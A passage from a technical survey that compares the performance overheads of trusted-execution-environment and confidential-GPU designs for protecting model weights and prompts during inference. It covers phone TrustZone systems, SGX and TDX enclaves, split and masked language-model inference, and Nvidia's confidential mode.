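|---|---|---|
| Simple secure version, without the NPU | Three sets of realistic tasks | 76.1–90.9% shorter |
| Unprotected model loaded from flash | The same tasks | 5.2–28.3% longer |
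| Unprotected model loaded from flash | 128 tokens | 22.2–55.3% longer |
| Unprotected model already in memory | 512 tokens | 13.0–18.9% longer |
| Unprotected model already in memory | Worst case | Up to 8.5 times as long |

The often-quoted maximum of 28.3% is an average over realistic tasks, and the result can be much worse for prompts of 128 tokens. With very short prompts, reading from flash takes longest and hides the time spent on the other steps. With long prompts, computation hides it. With medium prompts, the processor still has to handle allocation, decryption and its own share of the computation, and neither the flash reads nor the NPU's work takes long enough to hide all of that.

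The last row matters most for an assistant that someone uses all day. An unprotected app could keep its model in memory and answer a short question almost immediately, while TZ-LLM has to reload the weights unless it has kept them in memory. Keeping them there avoids that delay but leaves less memory for other apps, as a permanent reservation would.

All the weights are in secure memory once the first token has appeared, and decoding after that was only 1.3% to 4.9% slower than in the unprotected version.

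Other apps also slow down while the kernel moves their data, but only until prefill ends. Scores on Geekbench, a benchmark of everyday computing tasks, fell by up to 6.7% when TZ-LLM repeatedly started from cold.

### Protecting scattered pages instead

FlexServe avoids the search for contiguous memory. Arm processors can translate a program's memory addresses in two stages. The operating system controls the first stage, and a hypervisor, if there is one, controls the second. FlexServe adds a small monitor that removes a page from the second stage when the secure world takes it, so the normal world can no longer reach the page, wherever it lies in memory. The monitor also removes the page from the tables that devices use, so that devices cannot copy the weights.

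On a board with 16 GB of memory, half of it in use, Wu and colleagues found that allocating 8 GB contiguously took 6.44 seconds. An ordinary allocation of scattered pages took 0.56 seconds, and FlexServe's protected version took 0.57 seconds. Returning 8 GB to the normal world took 0.16 seconds with FlexServe and 0.50 seconds with contiguous memory.

FlexServe also shares the NPU differently from TZ-LLM. It reuses the normal world's driver and isolates it in a sandbox while secure jobs run, so it needs no second driver. Each mode change takes 0.21 milliseconds.

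When no weights were kept from earlier requests, FlexServe's time to first token was on average 7.15 times shorter than that of a simple TrustZone version running on the CPU. It was 1.43 to 2.42 times faster than a stronger baseline that used overlapped loading and the NPU but still allocated contiguous memory, and this gap narrowed as prompts grew longer. Decoding was on average 3.0% slower than in an unprotected version.

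The stronger baseline resembles TZ-LLM but is not the same system, so these results show the benefit of scattered pages on one board, not how much faster FlexServe is than TZ-LLM. The two teams work at the same institute in Shanghai and share two members, so their disagreement reflects a change of design more than competition between laboratories.

### The dispute over page-level protection

Wang and colleagues considered page-level protection for TZ-LLM but rejected it, mainly because the second stage of address translation slows ordinary apps for as long as it is on. In their Geekbench tests, the slowdown was 2.0% on average and 9.8% at most. Translating memory in larger blocks would reduce the slowdown, but few large blocks remain after a model has taken pages from all over memory. Moving data to make contiguous space also slows apps, but only at the start of a request.

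Wu and colleagues measured a similar average slowdown of 2.46% on a different set of programs. They therefore turn off the second stage when no secure request has arrived for some time. Turning it on again takes about 3 milliseconds, mostly to check that nobody has altered the monitor. They also found that contiguous allocation can disrupt apps more than TZ-LLM's tests suggest. During allocation, a database took on average 1.46 times as long to respond as it did with FlexServe, and at worst 2.49 times as long.

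The teams also differ on whether overlapping contiguous allocation with loading can hide the allocation time. Wang and colleagues allocated memory at 1.9 GB per second with one thread and 3.8 GB per second with four. Their flash storage delivers about 2 GB per second, so four threads can allocate memory much faster than the data loads. Wu and colleagues' allocation time of 6.44 seconds works out to only 1.2 GB per second, while their storage loaded 8 GB in 3.3 seconds. At those speeds, allocation takes about twice as long as loading and delays the whole sequence.

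More threads would help, but they take processor time from decryption and computation. Wu and colleagues found that running just decryption alongside prefill lengthened the computation from 2.83 to 3.33 seconds for a 128-token prompt. Overlapped work can therefore delay the answer even when it adds no separate wait.

Contiguous memory is a reasonable choice when the phone has plenty of free memory or prompts are long. With no other load on memory, FlexServe started about as quickly as the stronger baseline. Scattered pages help most when the phone's memory is nearly full and it answers short prompts from a cold start.

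Turning off page-level protection between requests does not fully answer Wang and colleagues' objection, because any weights still in those pages would become readable. The system has to erase them first, then load them again for the next request. Page-level protection therefore cannot provide both fast answers and no slowdown of other apps between requests. A protected virtual machine such as ASGARD's also isolates memory page by page. Wu and colleagues object that it needs its own operating system and keeps second-stage address translation on when idle. Moon and colleagues reduced their virtual machine's image to 17.4 MB, so the extra memory need not be large, but the slowdown from translation remains.

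## Slower computation in the secure world and access to accelerators

A layer that fits in secure memory can still run slowly there, because shielded layers usually run on the CPU, often on fewer cores and with simpler software than in the normal world.

Inference in the secure world is usually slowed most by losing access to the accelerator. Moon and colleagues explain that TrustZone assigns each accelerator to one world, and manufacturers usually choose the normal world. Reassigning an accelerator to the secure world isn't enough, because its drivers are often closed-source and written for a mainstream operating system, so they don't run on the secure world's small operating system.

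Secure code also tends to have fewer threads available. Tramèr and Boneh ran their SGX enclave on a single thread after finding that spreading a network over several brought no noticeable gain. Later enclaves, such as the eight-core one that Truong and colleagues tested, use several cores. On a phone, OP-TEE runs a command on the core that made the call, so a layer that used four cores in the normal world may have only one in the secure world.

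Large machine-learning libraries are hard to move into an enclave because they rely on operating system services, so Tramèr and Boneh wrote a small one. Outside the enclave, it ran about as fast as TensorFlow on the same kind of processor, so a simple library need not be slow. However, a single inefficient routine can slow inference considerably, as ShadowNet's square root routine did.

Some chips also encrypt secure memory, which delays every read that misses the processor's cache. TrustZone doesn't encrypt memory. In tests by Chrapek and colleagues on recent Xeon servers, SGX, which does encrypt it, lowered a language model's throughput by only about 5% to 6%.

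None of this slows the processor core itself. Liu, Chen and colleagues found that training a small network wholly in the secure world of a Raspberry Pi took 14% longer than training it in the normal world.

### The source of "up to 50 times"

Papers on split inference often state that a TEE makes a network up to 50 times slower. Zhang and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the TEE's limited computing speed and cite *Slalom*. The figure comes from a table in which Tramèr and Boneh compare ways of outsourcing inference. The table gives an unprotected GPU at least 50 times the throughput of a network running inside an SGX enclave.

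The figure of 50 comes from comparing one thread of a desktop Core i7-6700 with an entire TITAN XP graphics card. For large networks such as VGG16, the enclave's time also includes paging. The figure was originally a minimum, but later papers reported it as a maximum.

Zhang and colleagues' own results exceed that maximum. On their desktop, the unprotected GPU classified images about 75 times as fast as the enclave with AlexNet, 67 times with VGG16 and 38 times with ResNet18.

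A fiftyfold slowdown is therefore a reasonable rough estimate for giving up a desktop GPU, but not for shielding a layer that would have run on the CPU anyway. Suppose a phone's accelerator is 12 times as fast as its four main cores combined, and the trusted application can use only one core. A shielded layer then runs up to 48 times slower, even if that core runs at full speed. On a phone without an accelerator, the same layer runs at most four times slower.

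### CPU time in DarkneTZ

*DarkneTZ* compares the two worlds on the same CPU, with no accelerator on either side. The test board, a HiKey 960, has four fast and four slower Arm cores, 4 GB of memory and 16 MiB of secure memory. The board normally adjusts its clock speed to its temperature, so the team fixed the fast cores at 903 MHz, well below their usual 2,362 MHz, and paused for two minutes in each trial. The absolute times are slow for this hardware as a result, so the ratios between them are more useful.

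The team tested small versions of two image classifiers, AlexNet with five convolutional layers and VGG-7 with seven. The images measured 32 × 32 or 64 × 64 pixels. Starting from the output, it moved layers into the secure world one at a time until no more would fit, and ran each configuration 20 times.

Inference used about 3% more CPU time with only the last layer shielded, but up to 10 times as much with as many layers shielded as would fit. The paper's abstract gives the maximum overhead as 10%, but in the detailed results that figure is for training.

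The sharp rise came when convolutional layers moved into the secure world. Most of it was recorded as kernel time, which rose from about 0.1 to 0.6 seconds. Linux in the normal world counts all secure-world work as kernel time, so this figure doesn't separate calculation from preparation.

Each test ran a single inference from a fresh start, so the processor had to load the TEE's libraries, create the trusted application and allocate secure memory. The team suggests that these steps caused much of the rise. According to the paper, later inferences with the same loaded model need no extra CPU time, although its charts show only first runs. The tenfold increase therefore applies to an app that starts from scratch for every photo. An app that keeps its model loaded, or creates the trusted application before the user needs it, should avoid most of the increase.

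Creating the trusted application explains at most part of the rise in CPU time, because the version with one shielded layer also created it and used only 3% more. Allocating memory for the convolutional weights probably accounts for more of the rise, and the convolutions themselves may too.

The 3% figure is also less encouraging than it looks, because the "last layer" in these tests contains no weights. It consists of the softmax function, which turns the network's scores into probabilities, and the cost function used in training. Shielding these functions hides the model's confidence scores, which makes it harder to find out whether a particular record was in the training data, but a thief could still copy every weight from the normal world.

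The same caution applies to six larger networks, from 4 to 159 MB, in which the team shielded only the final steps. CPU time, memory use and power consumption each rose by less than 2%. CPU time tended to rise by a smaller percentage in the larger networks, because the shielded work was a smaller part of the total.

### Moving the NPU into a protected virtual machine

A design can avoid most of the slowdown by letting the secure world use the accelerator. TZ-LLM does this on TrustZone by splitting the NPU driver between the two worlds. Moon and colleagues describe the drawbacks of two earlier TrustZone designs. GPUReplay can only repeat accelerator jobs it has already recorded, and StrongBox requires changes to the secure monitor, which is proprietary software on most phones.

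Their own system, ASGARD, uses a protected virtual machine. It runs a trimmed version of Linux, so the manufacturer's NPU driver works without changes. A small trusted hypervisor decides which memory each side can reach. When the virtual machine asks for the NPU, the hypervisor does three things:

1. It gives the virtual machine sole access to the NPU's control registers.
2. It lets the NPU reach the virtual machine's memory and keeps other devices out.
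3. It directs the NPU's completion signals to the virtual machine.

When the virtual machine releases the NPU, the hypervisor removes this access and resets the NPU so that no model data remains in its registers. On the test board, with a Rockchip RK3588S chip, acquiring or releasing the NPU took less than 0.04 milliseconds.

The virtual machine needs more memory than its 17.4 MB software image takes up. In the tests it had 512 MB, all of which the normal world's operating system has to keep in place. By comparison, the weights and activations of SSD-MobileNetV1, one of the test networks, took up less than 20 MB.

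### Interrupts and the exits they cause

With direct access, the NPU computes at full speed, but its interrupts still cause delays. An interrupt is a signal that makes the processor stop its current work and respond to a device. The NPU sends one when it reaches an operation it can't run and has to hand over to the CPU.

The normal world's operating system handles all interrupts first, so each one takes a detour before the virtual machine can act on it:

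1. If the processor core is running the virtual machine, it exits to the normal world.
2. The normal world's operating system accepts the interrupt and enters the virtual machine with a virtual copy of it.
3. The virtual machine acknowledges the copy and exits again.
4. The operating system re-enables the real interrupt and returns to the virtual machine, where the NPU driver finally runs.

This delivery took 3.684 times as long as delivery to a driver in the normal world.

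SSD-MobileNetV1, which finds objects in photographs, has several branches that end in operations the NPU can't run, such as reshaping data. Inference software usually finishes one branch before starting the next, so it alternates repeatedly between the NPU and the CPU. Moon and colleagues reduce the alternation by grouping operations before the model runs:

1. The algorithm collects every NPU operation whose inputs are ready. It adds any NPU operations that become ready as a result, and continues until there are none left to add.
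2. It then collects CPU operations in the same way.
3. It alternates between the two kinds until it has placed every operation in a group.

For SSD-MobileNetV1, this collects the CPU operations from different branches into one group and cuts the number of exits from 13 to 2. The table shows results for six networks, with latency measured relative to the same model running unprotected on the NPU.

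| Network | Exits, usual order | Exits, grouped | Change in latency, usual order | Change in latency, grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV1 | 1 | 1 | +1.39% | same |
| InceptionV3 | 10 | 10 | +2.62% | same |
| SSD-MobileNetV1 | 13 | 2 | +3.47% | −1.36% |
| SSD-InceptionV2 | 18 | 10 | +2.11% | +0.85% |
| Lite Transformer encoder | 26 | 16 | +15.16% | +6.07% |
| Lite Transformer decoder | 38 | 20 | +33.88% | +3.26% |

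Lite Transformer, a small text model, gains the most because it finishes in about 3 milliseconds or less, so each exit takes up a larger share of its time. Grouping does not help MobileNetV1 and InceptionV3, which have no parallel branches with CPU operations to combine. Grouping left peak memory use unchanged in all four networks where it reduced exits.

The unprotected version of SSD-MobileNetV1 presumably ran its operations in the usual order and would probably run faster with grouping too, so the negative figure doesn't mean that protection speeds up a model.

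Exits may take longer on future phones. Moon and colleagues expect this under Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture, because each exit has to pass through the secure monitor. Grouping would then save more time.

### Masking compared with switching

Moon and colleagues also compared ASGARD with ShadowNet, which sends disguised linear layers to the normal world. They simulated ShadowNet on the same board, with and without its disguises, and ran MobileNetV1 1,000 times in each version. ASGARD took 2.01% longer than the unprotected model. It was 4.333 times faster than the full ShadowNet simulation and 1.430 times faster than the version without disguises. Relative to the unprotected model, the times are:

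| Version of MobileNetV1 | Relative latency |
|---|---|
| Unprotected, on the NPU | 1.00 |
| ASGARD | 1.02 |
| ShadowNet without masking | 1.46 |
| ShadowNet | 4.42 |

Full ShadowNet adds 3.42 times the original running time. Switching between worlds, sending layers to the NPU one by one and running the rest on the CPU together add 0.46 times. Masking and unmasking add the other 2.96, or about 87% of the added time. Faster switching would therefore help this design much less than faster masking. In ShadowNet's own tests on MobileNets, loading masks and calculating in the trusted application also took up nearly all of the added time.

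The measurements exclude the time for passing messages between the worlds. ShadowNet exchanges data at every linear layer, while ASGARD mainly needs to receive the input and return the result. Including this time would widen ASGARD's lead and lower masking's share of ShadowNet's added time below 87%. The comparison also uses an NPU, which makes the unprotected model very fast. That may be why ShadowNet's relative slowdown is larger here than in its original tests on a CPU.

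### GPUs with built-in protection

Nvidia's H100 and some newer data-centre GPUs have a confidential mode that works with a protected virtual machine on the CPU. The GPU and the virtual machine encrypt the data that passes between them. The GPU decrypts the data it receives and computes on it normally, so the whole model can run under protection without masks or partition points. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) reports that a B300 GPU in this mode multiplied matrices at 99.8% of its normal speed.

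Overheads for complete language models vary much more. Chrapek and colleagues measured throughput overheads of 4.4% to 7.5% on an H100. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) reports overheads of 35.0% to 62.8% on the newer H200.

The higher figures, 35.0% to 62.8%, compare an ordinary protected virtual machine and GPU with a normal virtual machine and an H200 with its protection off. EnclaveX, which checks which program is running before it releases secrets such as decryption keys, was as fast as the ordinary protected virtual machine, so the overhead doesn't come from EnclaveX itself. Chrapek and colleagues used the same kind of baseline, renting two virtual machines with H100s from Microsoft's cloud, one confidential and one not, so the choice of baseline doesn't explain the gap.

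Part of the gap probably comes from how the papers calculate percentages. In EnclaveX's tests, the time between tokens rose by 35.2% to 73.9%. If throughput had fallen by 62.8%, each token would have taken about 2.7 times as long. The figures are much more consistent if 62.8% is how much faster the unprotected system was than the protected one, which would mean that throughput fell by 39%.

*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) also calculates its percentages this way and reports gaps of 11.5% to 21.1%. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports direct losses. The table puts the results on roughly the same scale.

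| Source | GPU | Model | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 | Llama 2 7B | 4–8% |
| Wang, Waqas and Smith | H100 | Mistral-7B and Qwen3-30B | 10–17% |
| Schambach and colleagues | H200 | Llama 3.1 8B | Probably 26–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Qwen3-8B, standard software | 34–39% |

The remaining differences probably depend mostly on software and on how long the GPU works between exchanges with the CPU. Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, found that submitting one job to a B200 took 15.7 microseconds in confidential mode and 3.5 without it. In one test, a model with nine billion weights needed about 185 submissions for each step of text generation. Confidential mode lengthened the step from 4.51 to 6.79 milliseconds, or by about 50%. The same 2.28 milliseconds would add less than 8% to a step that takes 30 milliseconds.

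This fits the results from the H100 and the H200, where the overhead fell as the GPU handled more requests at once. Schambach and colleagues used a small model with 8-bit weights and highly optimised software, which makes each step short and the fixed delays more noticeable. But the tests differ in model, software, processor and GPU, so they don't show how much each difference contributes.

Confidential mode can also stop copying and computing from overlapping. Inference software normally copies the latest tokens back to the CPU while the GPU starts its next step. On the B200, the encrypted copy made the software wait, which left the GPU idle. Asad and Grunseid moved the copy to a separate thread, which cut the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, about the same as without confidential mode.

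With the software changes, the reported loss on a single GPU is under 1%. That figure comes from a model with 72 billion weights, whereas the 34–39% loss comes from one with 8 billion. Each step takes longer in the larger model, so fixed delays take up a smaller share of the time. Comparing the two figures therefore exaggerates the effect of the changes.

Encrypted copying also slows down model loading. On the B200, large transfers ran at about 10 GB per second, and adding CPU threads didn't help. *The Serialized Bridge* reports that a 120-billion-weight model took 287 seconds to load with the default software. This delay matters mostly on servers that change models often rather than keeping one loaded. Confidential mode reserves only 700 MB of the B200's roughly 183 GB of memory.

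### When protected accelerators make splitting unnecessary

If a model fits on one protected GPU, a company has little reason to split it to keep its weights secret. Even a 39% loss of throughput makes inference only about 1.6 times slower, while TEESlice was 1.4 to 11.1 times slower than an unprotected GPU in its image tests. The protected GPU also protects all the weights.

Larger models need several GPUs, and the H100 doesn't encrypt the direct links between them, so protected data has to pass through the CPU. Combining virtual machines that have one H100 each is also slow. Chrapek and colleagues put the limit for data moving between them at about 3 GB per second, compared with 40 without protection. Nvidia's later Blackwell generation encrypts the direct links between GPUs. With a 229-billion-weight model, Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of about 1.5% on four B200s and 3% on eight,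 for prompts of about 1,000 tokens and answers twice as long. With answers of 256 tokens, the loss on eight GPUs rose to 14%.

Physical access is a further concern for a company that installs its model on a customer's server. The H100 does not encrypt its own memory, so its protection is weaker against someone who can open the machine.

A protected CPU may be enough for a small model with few users. Chrapek and colleagues calculated that, with few simultaneous requests, a protected H100 could cost up to twice as much per token as a CPU with TDX. The CPU's price advantage disappeared at 128 simultaneous requests.

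Most customers' devices have no protected accelerator. In 2025, Chrapek and colleagues listed only H100 and B100 systems as supporting Nvidia's confidential mode, not the older A100. The desktop and laptop graphics cards in the *Slalom* and *Amulet* tests also lack it. Such computers must still either run the whole model slowly on the CPU or split it.

Phones could use ASGARD's approach, but a manufacturer would have to build it into the hypervisor, which an app developer can't do. The work also differs from chip to chip. On Google's Pixel 6, for example, only the secure world can reset the accelerator, so each handover would need extra world switches.

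## Language models that pay the boundary cost for every token

An image classifier runs its layers once per picture, but a language model runs all its layers again for every token (a word or part of a word) it writes, because each token depends on the ones before it. A split language model therefore repeats every switch, copy and mask for each token, so a delay too short to notice in a photo app can slow a chatbot badly.

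Nearly all current language models are Transformers, whose layers have two parts. Attention lets each token draw on earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. If the secure world keeps the non-linear steps and sends the matrix products to a GPU, each layer has four groups of products to send:

1. The query, key and value products prepare a token for attention.
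2. The output product combines the results of attention.
3. The gate and up products widen the activation in the feed-forward network.
4. The down product narrows it again.

Non-linear steps separate these groups, so each group needs its own round trip.

A hypothetical model with 32 layers and four groups per layer makes 128 round trips per token. If each round trip takes 0.25 milliseconds, they add 32 milliseconds per token, which limits the model to about 31 tokens a second even if computation takes no time. A 200-token answer needs 25,600 round trips, which take 6.4 seconds. An image classifier with 128 round trips would incur the 32-millisecond delay only once per image.

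The assumed 0.25 milliseconds is realistic for a GPU. Nayan, Zhang and Sun (*SecureInfer*, 2025) measured 0.2 to 0.3 milliseconds to move one result from the GPU to the CPU. Entering the enclave adds much less time, since 128 calls at 4.9 microseconds each on a patched SGX processor take 0.6 milliseconds.

### Small transfers in decoding, huge ones in prefill

During decoding, each crossing carries little data. An activation of 4,096 two-byte values takes up 8 KB, which crosses in under a microsecond at 10 GB per second. Some of the products return several times as much data, but the fixed delay of 0.25 milliseconds is still much longer than the transfer time, so a faster connection would barely help. Batching can spread the fixed delay over a server's many users, but a customer's own device usually has only one user.

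Prefill processes all the prompt's tokens at once, so it needs only one set of round trips, but each carries much more data. With a 6,000-token prompt, the activation grows from 8 KB to 49 MB. *LLMs in Cloud* (Noor, Rafee and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar contrast inside an unprotected GPU, where arithmetic limits prefill and memory bandwidth limits decoding.

Attention produces far more data than this. It compares each token's query with the key of every token up to that point, and each comparison gives a score. Softmax turns the scores into weights, which determine how much of each earlier token's value to add to the result. A layer does this separately in each of its attention heads. With 6,000 tokens and 32 heads, the scores for one layer take up

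> 6,000 × 6,000 × 32 × 2 bytes ≈ 2.3 GB

Doubling the prompt length quadruples the number of attention scores. A careful program could skip nearly half of them, because no token attends to later tokens. Software for unprotected GPUs usually avoids storing the full table of scores by processing it in small blocks. But if softmax runs in the secure world, every computed score has to cross the boundary, and the resulting weights have to cross back.

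### Bounce buffers and the key-value cache

*Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measures these transfers and presents VeriAttn, a system built to reduce them. VeriAttn checks that an untrusted GPU has computed attention correctly, but it does not hide the weights or the prompt from the GPU. Its results still help estimate the overhead of a split that hides the weights, because that split must move the same data and also mask it.

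The secure world in these tests is a TDX virtual machine. The GPU cannot read the virtual machine's private memory, so the virtual machine copies data into a bounce buffer in shared memory, and the data then crosses the PCIe bus to the GPU. Results return by the same route.

The extra copy prevents the fastest kind of transfer. A GPU can fetch data directly from "pinned" memory, which the operating system does not move. The operating system can move ordinary, "pageable" memory, so data there needs an intermediate copy. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier finding that pageable transfers in TDX reach only 50% to 75% of pinned throughput. They could not pin the shared memory in their own virtual machine either.

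On the test machine, one processor thread copied data from private to shared memory at up to 32 GB per second, and the transfer from there to the GPU ran at about 15 GB per second. Done one after the other, the two steps move about 10 GB per second. At that speed, one layer's 2.3 GB of scores would take about 0.23 seconds to cross. Sending the scores in and the weights back for all 32 layers would take more than 14 seconds before the first token appears.

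During decoding, the problem with attention is instead the key-value cache, which grows with every token. It stores the keys and values of earlier tokens so the model doesn't have to recompute them. In the illustrative model, each token adds 4,096 key entries and 4,096 value entries per layer, or about 0.5 MB across all layers. After 10,000 tokens, the cache takes up 5.2 GB. Many recent models share keys and values between heads, which can cut the cache to a quarter of that size or less.

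A busy server may not have enough GPU memory for every user's cache and has to keep the rest in the virtual machine's private memory. If the GPU has room for only 2,000 of the 10,000 tokens, the server has to move the other 4.2 GB to the GPU for every new token to compute attention, which takes about 0.4 seconds. Sharing keys and values to shrink the cache to a quarter of its size reduces this to 0.1 seconds, which still limits the model to ten tokens a second.

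### VeriAttn's remedies

VeriAttn runs both the matrix products and softmax's exponentials on the GPU, so the GPU can finish attention without waiting for the secure world. The virtual machine then checks the results. It checks the matrix products with a secret random vector, much as Slalom does, but uses ordinary decimal numbers and allows a small tolerance for rounding.

The virtual machine can check the GPU's exponentials because multiplying exponentials adds their exponents. It takes the values the GPU returns, raises each one to a secret whole-number power, multiplies the results and takes the logarithm of the product. This logarithm should equal the sum of the original scores, each multiplied by its secret number. The check requires one logarithm per row of scores instead of thousands of exponentials. For a 6,000-token prompt on Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion weights, checking the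 exponentials took 0.12 seconds, while recomputing them in the virtual machine took 2.34 seconds.

The checks caught every error the team introduced and rejected no correct results. However, the errors were random changes of about 1%, and a deliberate attacker might choose smaller or better-hidden ones.

The GPU still has to return the table of exponentials to the virtual machine for checking, so the data moved during prefill grows with the square of the prompt length. But a table of this size now crosses the bus once instead of twice. VeriAttn also splits attention into groups of heads, and each group's exponentials into bands of rows. The GPU computes one band while an earlier one crosses the bus and the virtual machine checks another. Short prompts run best with a few large pieces, because managing many small ones takes too long.

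For decoding, VeriAttn divides the attention work between the two processors. The GPU handles the cached tokens in its own memory and some of the others, and the virtual machine handles the rest where they are. Each side returns a weighted sum U and the total of its weights Z, and combining them gives the same result as ordinary attention:

> attention output = (U from GPU + U from virtual machine) ÷ (Z from GPU + Z from virtual machine)

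This works because decoding does little arithmetic on each value it reads. According to Chen and colleagues, the H20 GPU in their tests has more than 100 times the computing speed of a modern server processor, but only about eight times the memory bandwidth. The processor can therefore read its share of the cache much faster than it can send that share to the GPU. When the whole cache started in private memory, sending only 40% to 60% of it to the GPU usually worked best and was up to 1.7 times as fast as sending everything.

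### When splitting is slower than full protection

The VeriAttn tests used four models with 3 to 14 billion weights, each answering one request at a time. They compared VeriAttn with an ordinary split, which keeps softmax in the virtual machine, and with a fully shielded model. The table shows how many times faster VeriAttn was than each.

| Measure | Against ordinary split | Against fully shielded model |
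|---|---|---|
| Time to first token, 6,000-token prompt | 2.60–3.38 | 3.14–5.19 |
| Time per output token, 10,000-token answer | 3.86–5.42 | 2.21–3.15 |

The second row shows that ordinary splitting, despite adding a GPU, made decoding slower than running the whole model in the secure world. The ordinary split took at least 3.86 times as long as VeriAttn, while the fully shielded model took at most 3.15 times as long. Across all four models, the ordinary split took 1.2 to 2.5 times as long as the fully shielded model.

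In prefill, the two ranges overlap, so they don't show which baseline was faster for each model. For attention alone, the ordinary split was slower in prefill too. It saves time elsewhere because the GPU speeds up the feed-forward network and the other large matrix products, which don't require moving tables of attention scores.

The decoding result depends on the team's decision to let the GPU hold only 2,000 tokens of the cache. The GPU had 96 GB of memory and could easily have held 10,000 tokens for a single user, but the limit imitates a server with many users or very long conversations. On a device with one user and enough GPU memory, an ordinary split would not have to keep moving the cache and might well beat the fully shielded model.

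VeriAttn's speed is also hard to combine with secrecy, because the GPU carries out several linear and non-linear steps in a row and existing masks work for only one linear step at a time. Chen and colleagues leave this problem to future research.

### SecureInfer and its baseline

SecureInfer is designed to stop a device's user from copying the model. Nayan and colleagues ran it on a desktop computer with an RTX 4090 GPU, using a 300-token input and generating 50 tokens of output.

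| Version | Time to first token | Time between tokens | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected, on GPU | 57.41 ms | 57.46 ms | 17.40 |
| Unprotected, on CPU | 469.13 ms | 447.29 ms | 2.23 |
| Fully shielded | 563.64 ms | 553.30 ms | 1.81 |
| SecureInfer | 122.70 ms | 118.37 ms | 8.44 |

SecureInfer was 4.7 times faster than the fully shielded version and took 2.06 times as long per token as the GPU alone. The test model was a four-layer version of LLaMA-2. If its running time grew in proportion to the number of layers, a 32-layer version would produce only about one token a second.

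The GPU baseline is also slow, at 57 milliseconds per token. Four layers of the 7-billion-weight LLaMA-2 take up about 1.6 GB at two bytes per weight, and an RTX 4090 can read that much in under 2 milliseconds. In every version, producing a later token took almost as long as processing the 300-token input, which suggests the software reprocessed the whole text for each token instead of using a key-value cache. SecureInfer's overhead would probably be far more than 2.06 times if it were compared with a well-tuned GPU program.

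The paper also contradicts itself about what the enclave shields. According to the abstract, the enclave runs the non-linear layers, the attention projections, the feed-forward transformations and LoRA adapters (small sets of extra weights that customise a model). But the paper's list of components puts activation functions such as ReLU on the GPU and nearly all the large matrix products in the enclave. That would leave the GPU little to speed up, which does not fit well with the measured gain.

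The computer had a Core i9-14900KF, a 14th-generation desktop processor, and Intel had already removed SGX from that line. The enclave may therefore have run in a software simulation, which would leave out the delays of real memory encryption and real enclave calls.

Transfers probably account for little of the 61 milliseconds per token that SecureInfer added in this test. Four exchanges in each of its four layers, at 0.25 milliseconds each, would take 4 milliseconds. Computation in the enclave presumably took most of the rest. Sending data from the enclave to the GPU took less than 0.01 milliseconds, perhaps because the program could continue immediately after sending, but had to wait for the GPU to finish before reading a result.

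### A split with masks for every token

In *SpliTEE*, Batan Arachchige, Carpentier and colleagues (2026) tested two complete models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, using a TDX virtual machine and a GPU. Their system hides prompts from the server's operator, who already knows the weights. For each token, it sends the GPU six matrix products per layer, plus the final one that scores every word in the vocabulary, which makes 169 products for a model with 28 layers. The query, key and value products share an input, as do the gate and up products, so a program could group the 169 products into 85 exchanges.

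The tests used batches of 15 prompts, which spread the fixed delays over 15 answers. Even so, Llama took on average 8.4 times as long when split as it did on the unprotected GPU, and 14 times as long when fully shielded. For 800 tokens of output, Qwen took about 36 seconds split and 83 seconds fully shielded, or 45 and 104 milliseconds per token. These times are averages per prompt, so a single user outside a batch could have a different wait.

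When the masks were prepared in advance, the split took only 8% to 9% longer with masking than without it, a much smaller increase than in ShadowNet. Much of the remaining time is probably spent in the virtual machine, which still computes attention and the down product. The down product uses about a quarter of each layer's weights. When Chrapek and colleagues traced a model running wholly in TDX, attention was among the slowest steps, and its share of the running time grew with larger batches and longer inputs. A split that leaves attention in the secure world will therefore probably gain less as conversations get longer.

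Batan Arachchige and colleagues kept the down product inside because masking it caused rounding errors. They use ordinary decimal numbers instead of Slalom's finite field, so a very large mask destroys some digits of the value it hides. They therefore add only as much noise as a chosen privacy level requires. At their standard level, 84 of 100 answers were identical to the unprotected model's. With Slalom's masks and 8-bit rounding, none were identical, although most had a similar meaning. The adapted Slalom also took almost 5 seconds longer over 800 tokens.

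The limited noise protects less than Slalom's masks do, and its protection weakens with repeated use. The stated privacy level covers a single matrix product, but the GPU receives 169 masked inputs for every token. Under the paper's rule for repeated products, an 800-token answer would weaken the guarantee by a factor of several hundred. The team's attempts to reconstruct prompts failed at that level of noise, but a better attack might succeed.

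Masks also take up much more memory for text than for images, because each token needs new ones. For Llama-3.2-3B, the unmasking values for the gate, up and vocabulary products alone take about 2.3 MB per token, at four bytes per value. An 800-token answer therefore needs about 1.9 GB, about 35 times what Slalom stores for one image with VGG16.

As in Slalom, the secure world has to compute the unmasking values itself. It can prepare masks for many tokens together, reading each weight once for the whole batch, whereas decoding in the virtual machine reads every weight again for each token. Combining a small, fixed set of masks in new ways would take less preparation, but *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) warns that this weakens the protection.

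### Crossing less often

Moving more of each layer to the GPU reduces the work in the secure world. In *Securing Transformer-based AI Execution via Unified TEEs and Crypto-protected Accelerators*, Xue, Zhao and colleagues (2025) also send attention and softmax to the GPU in disguised form, aiming to protect both the model and the user's data. About 87% of the computation runs on the GPU, and they report speeds 4.0 to 6.1 times those of earlier approaches. If the remaining 13% takes 13% of a fully shielded model's time, the model could run at most 7.7 times as fast as with full shielding, however fast the GPU. Batan Arachchige and colleagues object that the disguise for the non-linear steps has no security proof.

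Crossing only at the beginning and end of the network saves much more. In *STIP*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) shuffle the rows and columns of a model's weight matrices so that each layer's output is in the order the next layer needs. The GPU can then run the whole network on shuffled numbers. A secure environment handles only four small operations, including converting the prompt into numbers and computing softmax in the first layer. They also tested a version that used the secure environment in every layer. The table gives the time in seconds for the same workload on A100 GPUs.

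| Model | No secure environment | In every layer | Only at the beginning and end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-1.5b | 0.98 | 2.26 | 1.03 |
| LLaMA2-7b | 1.81 | 3.38 | 1.96 |
| LLaMA2-70b | 8.64 | 31.32 | 9.45 |

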